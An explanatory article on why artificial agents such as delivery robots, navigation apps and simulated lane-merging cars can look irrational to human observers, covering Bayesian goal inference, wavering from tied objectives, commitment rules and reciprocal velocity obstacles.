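# Why an agent that follows only its own objective can look irrational to people, and what that does to trust

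## How people infer an agent's goals, and what counts as irrational

An artificial agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a program that plays cards. Its designers give it an objective, which is a quantity to maximise (a reward) or minimise (a cost), and the agent picks the actions that score best. People who share a road, a room or a game with the agent don't see the score, so they guess its goal from its actions. When they guess wrong, an agent that is choosing well can look hesitant, perverse or broken, and people may stop relying on it even if it works well. Roboticists, psychologists and researchers in AI planning have each studied part of this problem.

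### Objectives, plans and ties

A navigation app is a simple agent whose objective is to minimise travel time. Its plan is a whole sequence of actions, in this case a route from the car's current position to the destination. Traffic changes during the drive, so the app replans by computing a new route every few seconds. The driver follows only the next stretch of each route before another replaces it. Replanning is usually a good idea. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes an online experiment in which 234 people each solved route puzzles with a robot avatar, trying to visit a set of points as quickly as possible. Pairs finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan after each point the human reached than when it stuck to its original plan. Participants also preferred the replanning robot, especially early on.

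An agent can keep switching between plans when two or more score equally or almost equally. Suppose the ring road and the town centre both take about twenty minutes. Small changes in the traffic estimate put the ring road ahead by ten seconds, then the centre, then the ring road again, and the driver hears "left", "right", "left". This visible switching is called wavering, or oscillation in the technical literature. Each instruction is correct by the app's objective when the driver hears it, but the whole drive may take longer than either route would have. The usual solution is a commitment rule, also called hysteresis, which keeps the current plan unless another is better by a set margin, such as two minutes. With this rule, the driver will sometimes stay on a route that is a minute slower than the alternative.

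An observer is anyone who watches an agent and infers what it is trying to do. Some observers are also partners, whose own actions must fit with the agent's, like a driver merging next to a self-driving car, so a wrong guess has consequences for them. An objective is one-sided when it counts the outcome for only one of the parties. That party can be the agent or someone else, so a car built to count only the other driver's progress also has a one-sided objective.

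### Reading behaviour backwards

From infancy, people make sense of behaviour by assuming that it is an efficient way to reach some goal. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, summarise experiments in which infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, infants of nine and twelve months looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, and they had already seen the jump, so novelty cannot explain the result. The jump no longer made sense because there was nothing to jump over. Csibra and Gergely call the rule behind this the principle of rational action. Under this principle, a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach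 that goal, given the obstacles. Infants applied the rule even when the experimenters removed every cue that the circle was alive or moved by itself. If a plain shape on a screen can trigger this reasoning, a robot or a car certainly can.

Adults also interpret actions in terms of beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which an observer expects an agent to do whatever would best get it what it wants, given what it believes. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models this as a calculation in which the observer reverses the planning process to infer a goal from actions. Its opening example is a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns round and starts to run the other way. She may be acting erratically, have changed her mind about where she was going, or have finished an errand that nobody watching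 knew about, such as posting a letter. All three explanations fit what the observer saw. Much of the trouble with robots comes from observers who conclude that a robot is erratic when it is pursuing a goal they don't know about.

The calculation is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is how probable the observer finds a goal after watching. P(goal) is how probable the observer found it beforehand, and P(behaviour | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to behave in this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer works out the right-hand side for each candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to one. The assumption of rational action enters through the middle term, which falls exponentially with cost:

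P(behaviour | goal) ∝ exp(−β × extra cost)

For a movement that is still under way, the detour is the length of the best trip to the goal that includes what the agent has already done, minus the length of the best trip without it. The number β sets how strictly the observer expects efficiency. When β is near zero, even a long detour hardly counts against a goal, and when β is large, even a small one counts heavily.

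A delivery robot sets off across a courtyard. The café and the library are each 40 metres away, in somewhat different directions, and an observer thinks they are equally likely destinations. After 10 metres, the robot is 30 metres from the café and 34 from the library, so it has made no detour if it is heading for the café and a 4-metre detour if it is heading for the library. With β at 0.5 per metre, the weights are 1 and exp(−2), or about 0.135, so the observer should put the café at 88% and the library at 12%. If the observer knows that the robot goes to the library four times out of five, the weights become 0.2 and 0.108, and the probability of the café drops to 65%.

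If the robot instead zigzags for 30 metres and ends up 25 metres from both doors, either trip will be 55 metres long, including a detour of 15 metres. With equal priors, the two goals are back at 50% each, as if the robot had not moved. But these percentages do not reflect the fall in both weights to exp(−7.5), about 0.00055, which means the behaviour fits every goal on the observer's list very poorly.

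Suppose the robot was inspecting the courtyard's drains, and the zigzag was the shortest route past them all. An observer who initially gave that goal a 1% probability, and split the rest evenly between the café and the library, would now put it at about 95%. But an observer who had never thought of drains has given that goal a probability of zero. Each new observation only multiplies that probability, so it stays at zero however long the observer watches, and the observer will conclude that the robot is confused.

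Dragan applies the same mathematics to people who watch robots. The reward in the observer's formula is written with a hat, the mathematical sign for an estimate. People expect the robot to score well on the reward they think it has, which may not match the reward the designers wrote.

In three experiments with animated figures moving through simple mazes, Baker and colleagues found quantitative support for the idea that people make approximately rational inferences of this kind, though everyday settings are much more complicated than a maze with a few marked goals. Treger and Kaminka (2021), in *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition*, propose a rival account, in which people match what they see to plans they already know and infer the goal from the plan. Their algorithm, which combines such matching with the assumption of rationality, fitted an earlier set of human judgements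 significantly better than existing algorithms did. If they are right, an efficient plan can look senseless to people simply because they have never seen one like it, which would be a problem for machines that find unusual solutions.

Observers also make allowances for failed plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) points out that people recognise goals even in plans that fail, and that eighteen-month-old infants will help an adult whose attempt has gone wrong. The paper's program models the agent as a planner that can do only a limited amount of thinking at a time, so it plans part of the way, acts, and plans again. When an agent walks past a key, meets a locked door and has to go back, the program still infers which gem the agent was after. So backtracking alone does not hide an agent's goal, at least when the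 observer can see a reason for it. Someone thinking only of the café and the library can see no such reason for the courtyard robot's zigzag.

### Predictable, legible, explicable

Roboticists distinguish predictability from legibility by what the observer already knows. Predictability measures how well a robot's behaviour matches the expectations of an observer who knows its goal. Someone who knows that the robot is going to the café expects it to move in a straight line, so a straight line is predictable. Legibility measures how quickly and surely the behaviour reveals the goal to an observer who does not know it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two can conflict, because an exaggerated movement can make a goal clearer while departing from what an informed observer would expect. A robot that swung wide towards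 the café side from its first metre would show a stranger sooner where it was going, but it would puzzle the colleague who sent it there. Motion can also be unpredictable when the goal is clear, since abrupt replanning can surprise someone who knows exactly where the robot is headed.

Explicability depends on the observer's mental model, which is what a person thinks an agent wants, knows and will do. A plan is explicable to the extent that it is close to the one the observer would expect, given that model and their understanding of the task. An observer can know the agent's goal and still be wrong about something else. A person who believes that the delivery robot can climb steps will find it strange that it goes round by the ramp, although the ramp is its only way in. Planners can account for such false beliefs, but first someone has to find out what they are. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*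 (2026) uses 16 interviews with American drivers of semi-autonomous cars to study their "folk theories" of how their cars work. Drivers judge their cars by these theories, which need not resemble the software.

### Irrational, or only perceived as irrational

It is hard to judge whether behaviour is irrational when the goal is unknown. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) starts from the fact that anyone making good progress towards one goal is usually making bad progress towards the others. Its example is a cook who might be preparing fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasted effort for eggs and for soup, but an observer can't tell from this whether the cook is being rational. Heating the oven does suggest irrationality, because none of the three dishes needs it. So does getting out the frying pan, peeling some potatoes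 and then opening a can of soup, because a cook who keeps switching goals does poorly by all of them. The paper therefore defines one course of behaviour as strictly less rational than another if, for every candidate goal, the most efficient plan that includes the first is less efficient than the most efficient plan that includes the second.

The simple exponential formula cannot detect this sort of failure. If the courtyard robot adds ten metres of pointless circling to its path, the detour grows by ten metres for both the café and the library, so the extra factor cancels and the percentages don't change. A widely used variant does worse, because it can give the leading goal a higher probability as the agent behaves more aimlessly. In one of Masters and Sardina's grid examples, with three candidate goals, that probability was 42% when the agent first reached a certain square and 48% when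 it had looped back there for the tenth visit. Masters and Sardina's own formula reduces confidence as behaviour gets more wasteful, until all goals look equally likely.

An observer who tests "every candidate goal" can only test the goals they have thought of. The cook with the hot oven may be about to bake bread, which the observer had not considered. Masters and Sardina also mention deception, actual irrationality, and the agent that is "simply operating under an unanticipated cost model", and all of these can look alike from outside. *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the field by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), therefore distinguishes irrational behaviour from perceived irrationality. Following later work by Masters and Sardina, it defines irrational behaviour as behaviour that is poor whatever the goal. Perceived irrationality can arise when the observer does not know the agent's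 goals, when the agent's rewards differ from those the observer assumes, or when the two have different models of the game they are playing. For example, a learning program that tries actions at random looks aimless but may be exploring in order to do better later.

Perceived irrationality is the judgement that an agent's behaviour serves no goal, even though the agent may be optimising correctly. The observer is not always the one at fault. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's main example is the language model, which developers first train to predict the next word and which people then judge by whether its statements are true and consistent. A false statement can be a good prediction, but the person who asked the question still has a false answer. Calling the model rational by the standard of its training objective only moves the fault from the optimising to the choice of objective. When observer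 and agent disagree about the goal, we still have to ask which of them has the goal the agent ought to have.

Wavering can look irrational as a whole even when each choice is reasonable. When a driver obeys an app that keeps changing its route, the resulting zigzag is poor for every destination, so it meets Masters and Sardina's definition when compared with either of the two direct routes. An observer who sees the whole path therefore has fair grounds for calling it irrational. Each turn was still the best available on the latest estimate, so an engineer who reads the log can fairly say that the planner did its job at each step, although other road users have to deal with the whole path.

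Researchers have also studied navigation apps directly. In *Is Waze joking?*, named after the driving app, Abadie, Carillo and colleagues (2019) define perceived irrationality as the discrepancy between what a person expects and how the person perceives a smart system's recommendation. They build a conceptual model of how this perception forms and argue for studying it throughout a person's relationship with the system, not only at a single surprise. Their definition is wider than the one above because it requires only this discrepancy, so it would also cover a plainly faulty recommendation.

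*Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (Samson and Sumi, 2019) describes a trip that shows how ordinary such gaps are. At the start, the driver ignored the recommended route, which looked roundabout and unnecessary, and took a direct way to the main road. Later, at a fork on the expressway, the app recommended a branch that led away from the destination. This was a detour by distance, which the goal-inference formula counts against an agent, but it might have been faster. The driver kept to his regular route even though the app was showing heavy traffic on it, so it seems that displaying a reason is not always enough to make an odd-looking plan acceptable.

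### Trust, reliance and perceived safety

The driver at the fork did not follow the app, but he may still have trusted it, since he had switched it on. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an agent when doing so could harm them. It is a state of mind, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, often before and after some event. For example, Shill and Hakim (2024), in *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality*, used a four-stage survey to follow how trust changes when robots fail. Reliance is the act of following or depending on the agent, whatever the person says about trusting it. Researchers measure it by counting what people do, such as how many recommended turns a driver takes or how often a passenger grabs the wheel.

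People's use of a system doesn't always match their trust in it. A person who distrusts an automatic system may keep using it because the alternative is slow, because an employer requires it, or because they have no attention to spare for checking it. Habit can also keep people using a system they distrust. For *In Waze we trust*, Laor and Galily (2022) interviewed 50 Waze users to find out whether their use of the app resembled technological dependency. Conversely, a person may rate a system highly and still override it on a road they know well, because they are surer of their own judgement there. A low trust score after one strange manoeuvre is therefore weak evidence that people will stop using the machine, and their continued use does little to show that they were happy with the manoeuvre.

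Neither measure shows whether the agent deserves to be trusted. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish a person's trust from a system's trustworthiness, which depends on the setting. They recommend checking what people say about a robot's predictability against their behavior around it, such as how accurately they anticipate its next move and how often they step in.

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near an agent, not how safe the agent actually is. Researchers ask people for ratings during or just after an encounter, and some also record heart rate or other bodily signs of stress. They assess actual safety with other measures, such as contact force, the distance between bodies and the rate of collisions. Perceived and actual safety can differ in either direction. A soft, light robot that could hardly bruise anyone may still alarm people if it approaches fast and close, and Pagliarani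 and colleagues note that such approaches can trigger an involuntary startle. A heavy machine that repeats the same smooth movement all day may feel harmless even though it could break an arm.

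## A simulated car that wavered between two lanes

Two cars drive side by side on a two-lane road that ends after 100 or 200 metres, and each has to move into the other's lane before then. Motorway drivers face a version of this problem where an entry ramp lies just before an exit. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) simulated it with a person driving one car and a planning program driving the other. They wanted to know how much weight the program should give to the person's success relative to its own car's.

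### The lane-swap experiment

The program scores imagined futures moment by moment. A car earns nothing while it is in the wrong lane and up to one point per time step once it is in its goal lane, with slightly more for keeping to the middle. A collision costs ten points. The program works out this reward for each car separately and then combines the two:

R = α × R_robot + (1 − α) × R_human

Bansal and colleagues call α the selfishness factor. At α = 1 only the robot car's reward counts, at α = 0 only the human's does, and at α = 0.5 the two count equally.

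To choose an action, the program looks six seconds ahead in steps of one second. At each step, each car can accelerate, brake, hold its speed, steer left or steer right. That makes 25 combinations per step and about 244 million joint plans. A search with pruning can usually finish in a fifth of a second. The search picks moves for both cars, but the program can't steer the person's car, so the moves it picks for that car serve only as a prediction. The robot car carries out the first of its own planned actions, and 0.2 seconds later the program searches again from the new positions. When several plans share the top score, the program picks one at random.

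The researchers recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had a valid driving licence. Participants saw the road from above and drove with a keyboard. Their instructions were to reach the goal lane safely and naturally before the road ended, and nobody told them that a program was driving the other car. That car's indicator lights showed which lane it was supposed to be heading for. Each person drove 18 trials, which the researchers drew at random from twelve conditions (two road lengths and six values of α), and the analysis covers 325 recorded trials. This is how often each car failed to reach its lane in time:

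| α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot car failed | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Human driver failed | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |

The balanced settings worked best for both parties. People's average reward peaked at α = 0.4, and they merged fastest at 0.6, significantly faster than at 1. The robot car's merge times also varied significantly with α, and at 0.4 and 0.6 it did at least as well as the fully selfish version, even by its own reward. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to how the program predicts the person's driving. At α = 1, the search assumes the person's car will make whatever moves suit the robot car, so the program in effect predicts a driver devoted to getting the robot car across. Real drivers had their own lane to reach, so the selfish program probably had to keep revising its plan.

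The difference in failures between α = 0.6 and α = 1 could easily be due to chance. The published percentages are consistent with one robot-car failure in 47 trials at 0.6 and four in 60 at 1. At α = 0 they are consistent with 24 failures in 46 trials, and chance is not a plausible explanation for a rate that much higher.

The car at α = 0, which served only the human's goal, looked irrational. In the run that Bansal and colleagues plot, it steers towards its own lane and then back again. Even after the person has merged, leaving the robot car free to do the same, it keeps steering to and fro. Its objective gave it a reason to avoid a crash, because the person would lose ten points in one, but no reason to prefer one lane to the other. Every fifth of a second, the program chose at random among equally good plans that led to different lanes. A failure rate near one half is roughly what one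 would expect when both lanes score the same.

People also missed their own lane most often beside this car, even though its program optimised only for their success. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the car's unexpected behaviour may have disrupted their driving.

### What the drivers said about it

After each trial, participants answered, on three-point scales, whether the other car had been considerate of their goals and whether it had driven safely. From α = 0.2 upwards, the share of trials in which people called the car considerate fell as α rose. They rated the selfish car (α = 1) less considerate than the balanced ones, but it was not steering at random, since it reached its lane in more than nine out of ten trials. They rated the car at α = 0, which gave all the weight to the human's goal, least considerate.

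Bansal and colleagues call this surprising and explain it by saying that people reserve the word "considerate" for agents they take to be rational. This is a hypothesis, which they inferred from the low ratings and the look of the steering. Neither of their questions was about whether the car seemed to know what it was doing. Drivers may also have given low ratings simply because a car that drifts in and out of the lane they are trying to use is a nuisance, whatever they believe about its reasoning. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask drivers what they thought the car was trying to do, or compare it with a car that got in the way just as much while clearly heading somewhere.

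The study provides less evidence about trust, because neither question was about it. The safety ratings showed no clear trend, and every setting except 0.8 seemed safe to participants. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the view from above, which they say detached people from the situation, and that seems right. Participants using a keyboard were in no danger, so their ratings don't show that wavering has no effect on perceived safety on a real road.

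The indicator lights deserve more attention than they get in the paper. At α = 0, the car signalled for a lane to which its objective gave no weight. Drivers who took that lane to be its goal had read a wrong signal correctly. Watching more carefully would not have helped them predict the car, because the designers had given it one goal to display and another to pursue.

### Where ties come from

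If the score depends only on where the human's car ends up, any two plans that leave the human equally well off get the same score, however different they are for the robot car. Likewise, if the score leaves out the human, plans that are equally good for the robot car get the same score, however differently they affect the human.

Suppose a selfish car can choose between plan A and plan B, for example merging ahead of another driver or behind. Each plan is worth 10 to the car, but A is worth 8 to the other driver and B only 2. The car's selfish objective gives it no reason to prefer either plan. If it can switch freely and flips a coin at every choice, the probability that it keeps one plan through six choices is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1/32, and it switches 2.5 times on average. Now give the other driver's payoff a weight of 0.1 and the car's own a weight of 0.9. Plan A scores 9.8 and plan B scores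 9.2, so the car settles on A. In this case, the small weight both stops the car from wavering and leads it to pick the plan that is better for the other driver.

That example depends mostly on the assumption that the car "can switch freely", which is usually false. Suppose each of two destinations is three steps away and the car loses a point for every step. The two are tied, so the car flips a coin and takes one step towards A. Now A is two steps away and B is four, because the car would have to undo the step it has just taken. The tie is broken, so the car keeps heading for A. Most planners behave like this without being designed to, so a selfish car will normally drive steadily. Half the time it will drive steadily into plan B, which loses its partner six points, and the partner may well think it rude, but it won't look confused.

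Sometimes the first step does not break the tie, for example when the objective does not reward progress. The car at α = 0 gained no points for getting halfway to its lane and lost none for turning back, so each new search began from the same tie. An objective that gives full marks for arriving any time before a deadline has a similar effect while the deadline is far off. A robot with ten minutes to cross a room can set out, turn round and set out again without lowering its score.

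The other case is noise that exceeds the gain. Real machines estimate the value of a plan from imperfect sensors. In the example with a weight of 0.1, plan A leads by 0.6. If the estimated difference varies from one choice to the next with a standard deviation of 0.6, B will look better about 16% of the time, and the car will get through six choices without switching only about 35% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2, that rises to 99%. The weight the partner needs therefore depends on how good the sensors are.

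The failure table provides a rough test of this account. Raising α from 0 to 0.2 cut the robot car's failure rate from 52.2% to 10.3%. With any positive weight on its own goal, the car earns points for every moment it spends in its lane, so arriving earlier scores higher and its first step matters. Bansal and colleagues tested no values between 0 and 0.2, but a much smaller weight should have been enough in their simulation, because the program knew both cars' positions exactly.

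Balancing the objective does not remove every tie. Two people at a door can solve their problem in two equally good ways, depending on who goes first. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, found several such solutions in shared-workspace tasks, none of which could be improved for one party without making the other worse off. Their robot watches the person and infers which solution they are already acting on, so the partner's behaviour breaks the tie. (Wavering can also come from two parties who keep reacting to each other, as happens in corridors.)

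Newer planners that learn to drive or navigate from recorded examples often face near-ties, because they generate many candidate paths and score them. *SanD-Planner* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard case, a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. If consecutive plans switch sides, the robot's heading jitters and it may hit the obstacle. In the driving scenes that *CodeWAM* (2026) illustrates, a planner had 34 candidate plans. Between 20 and 30 of them continued acceptably from the plan already under way, but the candidate with the highest learned score never did. The scenes were picked for illustration, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show that the top-scoring plan can break with the previous one even when many compatible plans are available.

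### What the other driver can infer

Bayes' rule shows why the car's wavering can look random to an observer. Suppose a driver believes the other car is heading for a particular lane, then sees it take three sideways steps towards that lane and three away from it. A purposeful car that errs one step in ten would produce this sequence with probability 0.9³ × 0.1³, or 0.000729. A car that steers at random would produce it with probability 0.5⁶, or about 0.0156. The evidence therefore favours random steering by about 21 to 1.

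A ratio of that size should lower the driver's confidence that the car is purposeful from 95% to 47%. One step away out of six would not have lowered it, since that sequence favours "purposeful" by nearly 4 to 1. Two steps away would slightly favour "random". The simulated car made a choice every 0.2 seconds and could move sideways by 0.6 metres between choices, so in principle the whole sequence could take little more than a second.

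The calculation ignores the order of the steps, which a real observer would take into account. Three steps away followed by three steps back could be a swerve round a pothole, but alternating steps are harder to explain that way. The driver's list of explanations also leaves out the possibility that the car has a goal unrelated to this lane. Under that explanation, the sideways steps have the same probability as under "random", 0.5⁶, so the driver couldn't distinguish the two however long she watched the steering. If she decides that the car is steering at random, she is right about the steering and is mistaken only if she concludes that the car has no objective.

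People may also infer a state of mind from wavering. In a user study of robot movement, *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) found that more retreats, longer pauses and a slower approach made a robot seem both more hesitant and more fearful. A driver beside the α = 0 car could have thought it was timid. That would be kinder than calling it "irrational", because a timid driver still wants to get somewhere, but the questions Bansal and colleagues asked would not have distinguished between the two judgments.

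Experience with human drivers probably makes wavering stand out more. According to *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), human drivers tend to stick to a short-term plan even when the alternatives are almost equally good. The paper adjusts its driving model for this, because a driver who picked the best option at each instant would change manoeuvre too often to seem human.

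### Howard's catalogue of indecision

*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) lists fourteen ways in which a robot's behaviour can follow from its own logic and still look senseless to an observer. Howard calls them neuroses and compares their repair to psychoanalysis. The list is useful even without those terms, because it separates failures that an onlooker would lump together as dithering.

Howard uses the term "action flip-flop" for wavering over the first step of a plan while the world stays the same. The example is a small grid with a blockage in the middle and two symmetrical routes around it. Something as small as a rounding error, the order in which the search program stores its options, or a preference for saving energy that shifts as the battery warms up can change the choice. Sometimes the robot has two planning modules that recommend different but equally good first moves.

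The wavering is an example of a broader problem called plan churn, in which a robot keeps changing the first steps of its route for negligible gain. This makes it stop and start, and people find it hard to follow or work with. Howard proposes measuring churn by how often the robot replans and how much of the opening changes each time. Changing "right, right, up, up" to "up, right, right, up" takes two edits on a four-step plan, so half of the plan has changed, even though both versions are the same length and end in the same place.

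Near-ties can also stop a robot altogether. If committing to either route carries a small penalty, waiting another moment can score slightly better than moving, and this can stay true at every moment after that. Howard lists this separately as paralysis. An observer would see a stalled machine, though the cause is much the same as in flip-flop.

Howard finds a few conditions that recur across the catalogue: near-ties, frequent replanning with no commitment, and either limited visibility or preferences that drift. The same remedies also recur. A short commitment makes the robot carry out the next few steps before it reconsiders. A margin to switch, the rule that also steadies a wavering navigation app, keeps the robot on its current plan unless another is better by a certain amount. Smoothing replaces each estimate with a running average, so brief fluctuations have little effect. Howard adds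 overrides that let the robot drop its commitment when it detects danger, finds a very large improvement or sees something new.

These fixes are sensible, but Howard hasn't tested any of them on flip-flop or churn. The paper's only simulation covers a different problem, in which a robot on a ten-by-ten grid takes long detours around squares where it once found poisoned food. Howard also acknowledges that local fixes could miss a series of near-ties that each stay below the level that triggers a remedy but together cause a long delay.

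### What commitment costs

*When to Replan?* (2023) warns that replanning too often can make a robot's path oscillate, especially where many routes branch off. Replanning less could reduce this, but replanning also lets a robot adapt to the person next to it, as in Dragan's route puzzles. A commitment rule is meant to let the robot keep replanning while preventing pointless switches.

When plans A and B are exactly tied and the estimated difference between them has a jitter of 0.6, a car with no margin keeps one plan through six choices about 3% of the time. If the rival plan must lead by 1.2 before the car switches, that figure rises to 89%. If the road then changes so that the rival really is better by 1, the car switches only when noise adds the remaining 0.2. That takes 2.7 choices on average, or about half a second at five choices a second. If the rival becomes better by 3, the car will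 almost certainly switch at its next choice. A margin therefore mostly delays small improvements, which is a good tradeoff on a road where the urgent reasons to change plan are large ones.

A fixed commitment delays large improvements as much as small ones. At 15 metres per second, the starting speed in the lane-swap experiment, the car travels 15 metres during a one-second commitment, on a road that may be only 100 metres long. Smoothing also adds a delay. After five readings, a running average that gives each new reading a weight of 0.2 reflects only about two-thirds of a sudden change. Overrides help with both problems, but every override needs a threshold, and a risk estimate that hovers around that threshold can switch the commitment on and off. Howard's solution for drifting preferences, which uses one threshold for changing over and a different one for changing back, would work here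 too.

Traffic modellers have used margins for years. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, describe a lane-changing rule called MOBIL, in which a simulated driver compares the acceleration available in each lane. The driver changes lane only if it is safe and the total gain is large enough:

own gain + p × (neighbours' gain) > threshold

The threshold models a driver's tendency to keep to the current lane. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) explains that it rules out changes whose advantage is only marginal. The number p is a politeness factor, which is zero for an egoistic driver. So the rule contains both of the steadying devices discussed so far, a weight on other people's outcomes and a margin to switch. (Courtesy terms of this kind, and planners that nest a prediction of the human inside their own plan, matter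 more for self-driving cars in general.)

The best measurements of the benefits of continuity come from learned driving planners. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) notes that a planner which takes the top-scoring path in every frame risks making the vehicle tremble. Its system first finds the candidate path closest to the previous plan, then refines it using the previous frame's planning information, and only then picks by score. On 17 recorded turning scenes, the average mismatch between consecutive plans fell from 0.79 metres with the planner it was built on to 0.63, and the average collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.32%. On the full set of recordings, which is mostly straight road, the collision rate did not improve (0.09%, against 0.08% for the earlier planner). When the system drove a simulated car, it completed 18.1% of routes successfully, up from 16.7%. These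 gains are modest, and part of them comes from the rest of the system, but continuity did not require worse driving.

Song and colleagues found that drawing on two past frames did slightly worse than drawing on one. *Not All History Helps* (2026) addresses the same concern with a planner that varies its use of the previous plan according to whether the earlier motion still fits the traffic. *PLGRIM* (2021), on robots that explore unknown terrain, has the planner optimise how long to commit to a plan. The robot keeps to its previous plan for longer in normal operation, to avoid needless back-and-forth, and for less time when it meets a hazard.

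How long an agent should stick to a plan depends on how fast its world changes. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) recounts a 1991 experiment by Kinny and Georgeff with "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their plans, and "cautious" ones, which reconsidered before every step. Bold agents did better in worlds that changed little, and cautious agents did better in worlds that changed quickly. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for robots that plan with large language models. In its harder test, robots failed both when their plan was frozen and when they could replan without restriction. They succeeded 80% of the time with a controller that limited how soon they could replan or discard a new plan, and relaxed those limits after repeated failures. The same system also shortened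 the text that the planner had to read, so the success can't be attributed to the limits alone.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) gives a reason for an agent to keep a plan that has become slightly worse, even when it can replan effortlessly. The paper models agents whose plans break down partway through, and it penalizes every action that a revision changes, because supervisors, partners and later commitments may depend on the old plan. It proves that as the computation needed to make a new plan falls to zero, this penalty becomes the only reason to keep the old one. The program in the lane-swap experiment was close to this limit, since it made a complete new plan five times a second. On Tewari's account, its reason to hold a course was that the driver in the next lane might be depending on it.

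If a car commits to a plan for its partner's sake, the rule should protect what the partner relies on. A driver alongside needs to know whether the other car will go ahead or drop back, and its exact speed matters much less. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) distinguishes replanning that tries to keep the new plan similar to the old one from replanning that tries to honour the commitments other agents have built on, with a penalty for each one broken. A car could change only one action and still pass a similarity test, but that action might be the one its partner was counting on.

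A commitment rule would have stopped the α = 0 car from wavering. The car would have chosen a lane at random and stayed in it, and about half the time that would have been the lane it was signaling to leave. To the person beside it, the car would have looked stubborn or perhaps selfish, even though its only objective was that person's success.

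## A robot and a pedestrian meeting in a corridor

The car in the lane-swap experiment wavered because its objective gave it no reason to prefer one lane to the other. A robot with a definite destination can also waver if the person walking towards it keeps reacting to its moves. In a corridor, both are trying to reach the far end without bumping into anyone. The encounter can go wrong even if neither has a one-sided objective, because of what each assumes the other will do next.

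### When each party does all the avoiding

Many robots avoid moving things by computing a velocity obstacle. For a robot facing a pedestrian, this is the set of robot velocities that would eventually lead to a collision if the pedestrian kept walking at the same speed in the same direction. The robot picks a velocity outside the set, normally the one that takes it most directly towards its goal. This works well against something that holds its course, such as a suitcase on a conveyor belt. *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) shows that it works badly when the other party is running the same calculation.

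Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are 8 metres apart and heading straight at each other, each at 1 metre per second. They will draw level in 4 seconds, and they need 0.8 metres between their centres when they do. Each assumes that the other will hold its course, so each drifts to its own right at 0.2 metres per second to create the whole gap itself. Half a second later, each sees the other moving aside and calculates that it can go straight ahead and still pass at a distance of 0.9 metres. Both then stop drifting, although each was counting on the other to continue.

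| Time | Distance apart | Sideways gap so far | Other party's drift | Final gap if I go straight | What each one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 m | 0 m | none | 0 m | drifts right |
| 0.5 s | 7 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.9 m | goes straight |
| 1 s | 6 m | 0.2 m | none | 0.2 m | drifts right |
| 1.5 s | 5 m | 0.4 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.9 m | goes straight |
| 2 s | 4 m | 0.4 m | none | 0.4 m | drifts right |
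| 2.5 s | 3 m | 0.6 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.9 m | goes straight |
| 3 s | 2 m | 0.6 m | none | 0.6 m | drifts right |
| 3.5 s | 1 m | 0.8 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.9 m | goes straight |

The robot and the pedestrian pass at exactly the distance they needed, but each has changed direction eight times in four seconds. Each change would have been right if the other had held its course, but neither did. A commitment rule would reduce the number of turns, but if both kept drifting, they would end up 1.6 metres apart, twice as far as necessary.

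Van den Berg and colleagues solve this by having each party make half the correction. Its new velocity must be the average of its current velocity and some velocity outside the velocity obstacle. Equivalently, the rule forbids a velocity v whenever

2v − (current velocity)

lies inside the velocity obstacle. They call the set of forbidden velocities the reciprocal velocity obstacle.

In the corridor, each party now starts by drifting sideways at 0.1 metres per second, and the combined 0.2 is enough to avoid a collision. Half a second later, the robot checks whether it can go straight again. Its current drift is 0.1 to the right, so the rule tests 2 × 0 − 0.1, a drift of 0.1 to the left. That would cancel the pedestrian's drift and put the two back on a collision course, so the rule forbids going straight. Both keep drifting and pass 0.8 metres apart without turning back. Van den Berg and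 colleagues prove in general that once two parties have each made half of the correction, their old velocities stay forbidden.

The proof relies on strong assumptions about the pedestrian, who must follow the same rule as the robot, do exactly half of the avoiding and pass on the same side. A more general version allows unequal shares, but they must still add up to 100%, so if the robot does 30% of the avoiding, the person must do 70%.

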